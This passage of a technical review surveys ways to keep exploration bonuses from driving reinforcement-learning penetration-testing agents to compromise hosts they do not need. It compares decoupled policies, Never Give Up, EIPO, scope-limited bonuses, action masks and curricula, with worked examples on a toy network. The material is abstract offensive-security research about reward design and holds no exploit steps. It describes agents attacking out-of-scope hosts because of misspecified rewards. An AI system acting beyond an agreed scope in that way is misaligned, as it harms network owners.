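Fine-tuning might be easier for CLAP, the agent that combines PPO with RND. Yang and Liu calculate how much better an action turned out than expected, once for the task reward and once for the bonus, and add the two results. If they dropped the bonus part, the task-reward estimates would contain no old bonuses to unlearn, and only the policy would have to adjust.

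### Separate policies for exploring and acting

A designer can train a policy that never receives the bonus, instead of removing the bonus at the end. Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, train two policies at the same time. The exploring policy learns from the task reward plus the bonus and collects all the data. The acting policy learns from the same data but uses only the task reward. After training, the designer keeps the acting policy.

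Q-learning can use such data directly, because it estimates the value of the best next action whichever policy collected the data. An algorithm that adjusts the policy directly needs a correction. It multiplies each step's effect on training by

ρ = π_act(a | s) / π_explore(a | s)

which compares how likely the two policies are to take action a in state s. If the acting policy would attack the target with a probability of 0.8 and the exploring policy with a probability of 0.1, that step counts eight times. When the policies differ greatly, a few steps can dominate training and make it unstable.

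Schäfer and colleagues designed one of their two test environments, Hallway, so that seeking novelty could lead the agent away from the objective. The agent starts at the left end of a corridor. It earns 1 point when it first reaches a goal some way to the right, and another for every ten steps it stays there. In some versions, the corridor continues beyond the goal through empty cells, which offer novelty but no task reward. The table shows the average task return over all of training for agents with a count-based bonus. Both use A2C, an algorithm related to PPO.

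| Cells to the goal | Empty cells beyond it | One policy | Two policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 0 | −0.33 | 0.55 |
| 30 | 30 | −0.06 | 0.22 |

Using two policies worked better than using one in the longest corridors, but the largest gain came in the corridor with nothing beyond the goal, so the improvement can't come only from ignoring empty cells beyond the goal. With a curiosity bonus, one policy did better than two in that corridor (1.16 compared with 0.52).

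The Q-learning version matters most because many attack agents use Q-learning. It was the best method in the other environment, DeepSea, where the reward lies in the far corner of a grid and seeking novelty leads the agent towards it. In Hallway, its average return with the count-based bonus was negative in every corridor.

Schäfer and colleagues attribute much of the instability to the difference between the policies. In the example network, the exploring policy would normally take all six unneeded hosts before the target, so the data would rarely include the agent going straight from A to the target. If the exploring policy chose one of the eight actions at random on 5 per cent of steps, it would try the direct route only about once in 160 episodes.

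In tests, a penalty on the difference between the exploring and acting policies made the returns vary less. For an attack agent, the effect would depend on which policy the penalty changes. Making the exploring policy more like the acting one would reduce detours during training, but making the acting policy more like the exploring one could bring the detours back.

### A policy with a bonus weight of zero

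Never Give Up obtains its bonus-free policy from a single network. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues give the network the bonus weight as an additional input, so it learns an estimate Q(s, a, β) for each of several weights, including zero. To act without the bonus, the agent chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a, 0). For an agent in the example network that has just taken A, the correct estimates would be:

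| Bonus weight | Bonus per unneeded host | Value of the target | Value of an unneeded host | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99 | 97 | Target |
| 0.1 | 1 | 99 | 98 | Target |
| 1 | 10 | 99 | 146 | Unneeded host |

Two bonus weights would be enough in principle, but the researchers use more because the most exploratory policy and the bonus-free one can behave very differently, and a series of policies in between makes training more efficient. All the policies share one network, so what it learns while exploring can help the bonus-free policy even before the agent has earned any task reward.

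The policies also have different discount factors, 0.997 for the bonus-free policy and 0.99 for the most exploratory one. A factor of 0.997 would make attack agents give more weight to later rewards, but it would also narrow the gap in value between the direct route and a detour. In the example network, the gap for one detour would fall from 1.99 points to 1.30, so a smaller error in the estimates could lead the agent to take the detour.

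According to the paper, the method doubled its base agent's performance in all the hard-exploration games of a standard Atari set. But the most exploratory policies seek novelty until training ends, so on a network they would keep compromising unneeded hosts. The agent would also do this on a live network if it kept learning there in the same way.

### Adjusting the weight automatically

Chen and colleagues keep the bonus in the policy but require that it cost no task reward. Write J_task(π) for the expected discounted task reward of a policy π, and J_bonus(π) for its expected discounted bonus. Their method, *extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation* (EIPO), tries to solve the following problem:

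maximise J_task(π) + J_bonus(π)

subject to J_task(π) = the highest possible J_task

Only policies that are already best for the task satisfy the constraint, so the bonus can only break ties between them. In the example network, only the direct route qualifies, so no bonus, however large, can justify a detour. But if actions carried no penalty and the agent didn't discount future rewards, every route to the target would tie, and the bonus would favour compromising all eight hosts.

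During training, the highest possible task reward is unknown. EIPO therefore replaces the constraint with an adjustable number α, which increases the weight of the task reward:

r = (1 + α) × task reward + bonus

With a bonus of 10, detours in the example network stop being worthwhile once α exceeds about 4. To set α, EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and compares the two:

α ← α − step size × [J_task(mixed policy) − J_task(task-only policy)]

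Suppose the mixed policy compromises all eight hosts and has a task return of 85.5, while the task-only policy takes the direct route and has a return of 97.0. The mixed policy's return is 11.5 lower, so α rises and the bonus matters less. If the bonus instead helps the mixed policy find more task reward than the task-only policy, α falls and the bonus matters more.

EIPO trains the two policies in turn and uses data from one to update the other, which assumes they behave similarly. It switches when the current stage stops making progress, because switching after every update worked poorly.

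Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO on a small map with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom. Dots appeared in new places along the corridor each episode, so the corridor never became entirely familiar. Unneeded hosts on newly generated networks could have a similar effect. The dots distracted an ordinary RND agent, which did worse than an agent without a bonus. EIPO did better than both. Its α fell at first, stabilised when the agent found the goal, and rose after about a million steps.

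On the 61 Atari games, the researchers estimated how likely one method was to score higher than another:

| Comparison | Probability that the first method scores higher |
|---|---|
| RND against no bonus | 0.49 |
| EIPO against no bonus | 0.65 |
| EIPO against RND with a shrinking weight | 0.59 |

In most games α rose during training, which resembles a shrinking bonus weight, but in *Carnival* α fell near the end and the score jumped. A schedule that only reduces the bonus would have missed this improvement.

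These experiments also weaken the case for separate policies. Chen and colleagues adapted decoupled reinforcement learning to their RND agent. Across all the games, the adapted method did no better than single-policy RND when each was compared with an agent without a bonus. In the games where RND helps, the adapted method's average normalised score was 1.5, compared with 436 for EIPO. Although this wasn't a test of the original method, it suggests that keeping two similar policies isn't enough without the constraint on task reward.

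EIPO may work less well on networks than in games. It detects a detour only through the loss of task reward, and one detour in the example network lowers the return only from 97 to 95. If exploits could fail by chance, a single failed attempt would lower the return just as much, so EIPO would need to average over many episodes to detect the difference. Its gains were also less consistent when the bonus came from the curiosity module, which NDSPI-DQN uses.

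Like the other remedies so far, EIPO assumes the task reward is correct. If the simulator itself gives 10 points for every workstation compromised, the constraint requires the agent to collect those points.

### Rewarding only hosts within a permitted scope

A penetration tester normally agrees with the network's owner on a *scope*, the list of machines that the test may attack. The bonus can follow this list:

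r = task reward + β × m(h) × bonus

Here m(h) is 1 if the action's victim h is in scope and 0 if it isn't. If three of the six unneeded hosts in the example network are out of scope, the best policy compromises five hosts instead of eight, because it still earns a bonus for compromising the three unneeded hosts in scope. Limiting the scope to A and the target host would prevent every unneeded compromise, but the designer would already have to know the route to write that list.

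The agent may also have an indirect reason to leave the scope. If the bonus counts states of the whole network, compromising an out-of-scope host earns no bonus at the time, but it changes the state, so each later compromise within the scope produces a new combination and can earn another bonus. In the example, the three unneeded hosts in scope have 8 configurations alone and 64 together with the three outside it. The designer can avoid this by removing out-of-scope hosts from the data used to calculate the bonus. The agent would still have some incentive to attack an out-of-scope host that provides access to new hosts in scope.

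An agent with a scope-limited bonus can still attack out-of-scope hosts at random. A hard constraint prevents this, for example by removing every action against those hosts from the agent's list of possible actions, both during training and afterwards.

To reduce detours within the scope, the designer has to reward something closer to progress than the compromise of a host, such as the first compromise in each subnet. If the target host and the six unneeded hosts are all in the same subnet, an agent that goes straight to the target earns the same bonus as one that takes another host first. The agent would still earn a bonus for compromising a host in a subnet that doesn't lead to the target.

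Malegaonkar and colleagues study a simplified task in which an agent copies a sequence of k symbols and receives more observations only by copying more of the sequence. They prove that a bonus that depends on those observations and is never negative leaves the best policies unchanged, however large its weight. If the task reward comes only at the end, the proof also requires a discount factor above (k − 1)/k, which is 0.9 for ten symbols. The task resembles a network in which every host lies on the way to the target, but not one with many side branches.

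Limiting the total bonus is another option. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), an agent has four needs, for viewing, picking up, dropping and toggling objects. The agent gains bonus when an action reduces these needs and loses bonus as they grow over time. The gains and losses partly cancel, so the total bonuses of any two policies can differ by at most the sum of the absolute values of the four needs' weights, which is never more than 4. If a designer scaled such a bonus to keep the difference below 1.99, it could never make a detour worthwhile in the example network, however many unneeded hosts there were. Potential-based shaping gives a stronger guarantee, since it leaves the best policy unchanged.

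### Making the bonus unnecessary

An agent without a bonus also compromises unneeded hosts while it is learning the route to the target, but its reward gives it no incentive to continue afterwards. The difficulty is getting it to reach the target often enough to learn the route.

One approach is to *mask* actions that can't succeed, as NASimJax does. The simulator that Ondřej and colleagues use has 1,034 possible actions on a network of 11 hosts, but each action can refer only to things the agent has already discovered. They assume this leaves 10 to 100 valid actions at a time, which would raise the chance of picking a particular action at random from about 0.1 per cent to between 1 and 10 per cent. However, such a mask doesn't separate needed hosts from unneeded ones. After the agent takes A in the example network, attacks on all seven remaining hosts are valid.

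Choosing the host and the operation separately also makes learning easier, as it did for NDSPI-DQN on large networks, but an agent that makes the two choices independently can pick an operation that doesn't suit the host. In NASimJax's two-stage alternative, the agent first picks a host and then chooses among the actions for that host. Simon and colleagues report that this does substantially better on large networks than masking a single list of actions, but it can fail when combined with Prioritized Level Replay.

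Prioritized Level Replay is one way to create a *curriculum*, a sequence of training tasks suited to the agent's current ability. It stores up to 10,000 generated networks and often replays those with the highest estimated regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return. The agent earns its first rewards on easy networks. By a rough calculation from NASim's benchmark figures, an agent acting at random would reach the goal within 300 steps in about 94 per cent of episodes on a 3-host network, but in only 20 per cent on a 16-host one.

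The curriculum needs some networks that the agent can already solve. Simon and colleagues also tested ACCEL, which makes small changes to stored networks, such as moving a target or connecting two subnets. On densely connected networks of 40 hosts, agents with memory solved about 31 per cent of the test networks after training with ACCEL, less than half the share they solved after Prioritized Level Replay. The researchers explain that small changes can't produce manageable networks when nearly all the original ones are too hard.

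Curricula and masks remove the need for a separate bonus only if the agent learns well enough with them. Because NASimJax also rewards discovery, its results don't show how well these methods work when only the targets are rewarded.

### Which remedies have researchers tried on attack agents?

| Remedy | Where researchers tested it | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking bonus weight | Atari games | Score |
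| Decoupled reinforcement learning | DeepSea and Hallway | Task return |
| Bonus-free policy in Never Give Up | Atari games | Score |
| EIPO | A small map, Atari games and simulated robots | Score |
| Separate choice of host and operation | Attack agents on up to 150 hosts | Reward and number of steps |
| Masks and curricula | Attack agents on up to 40 hosts | Share of networks solved |

The evidence for remedies that keep a bonus therefore comes only from games and other simple tasks. The methods tested on attack agents make a bonus less necessary. None of the evaluations included a count of unneeded compromises.

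Researchers could add the missing tests to a direct experiment on bonuses. They would train agents with a strong per-episode bonus and one of four remedies: a shrinking weight, fine-tuning, decoupled policies or EIPO. Running each remedy 17 times for 100 million steps on 16-host networks would add 6.8 billion steps, or about 13 hours at the pace of Simon and colleagues' experiments. Training two policies at once would take longer. The researchers should also compare how quickly the agents learn, to check that the bonus still helps them find the target under each remedy.
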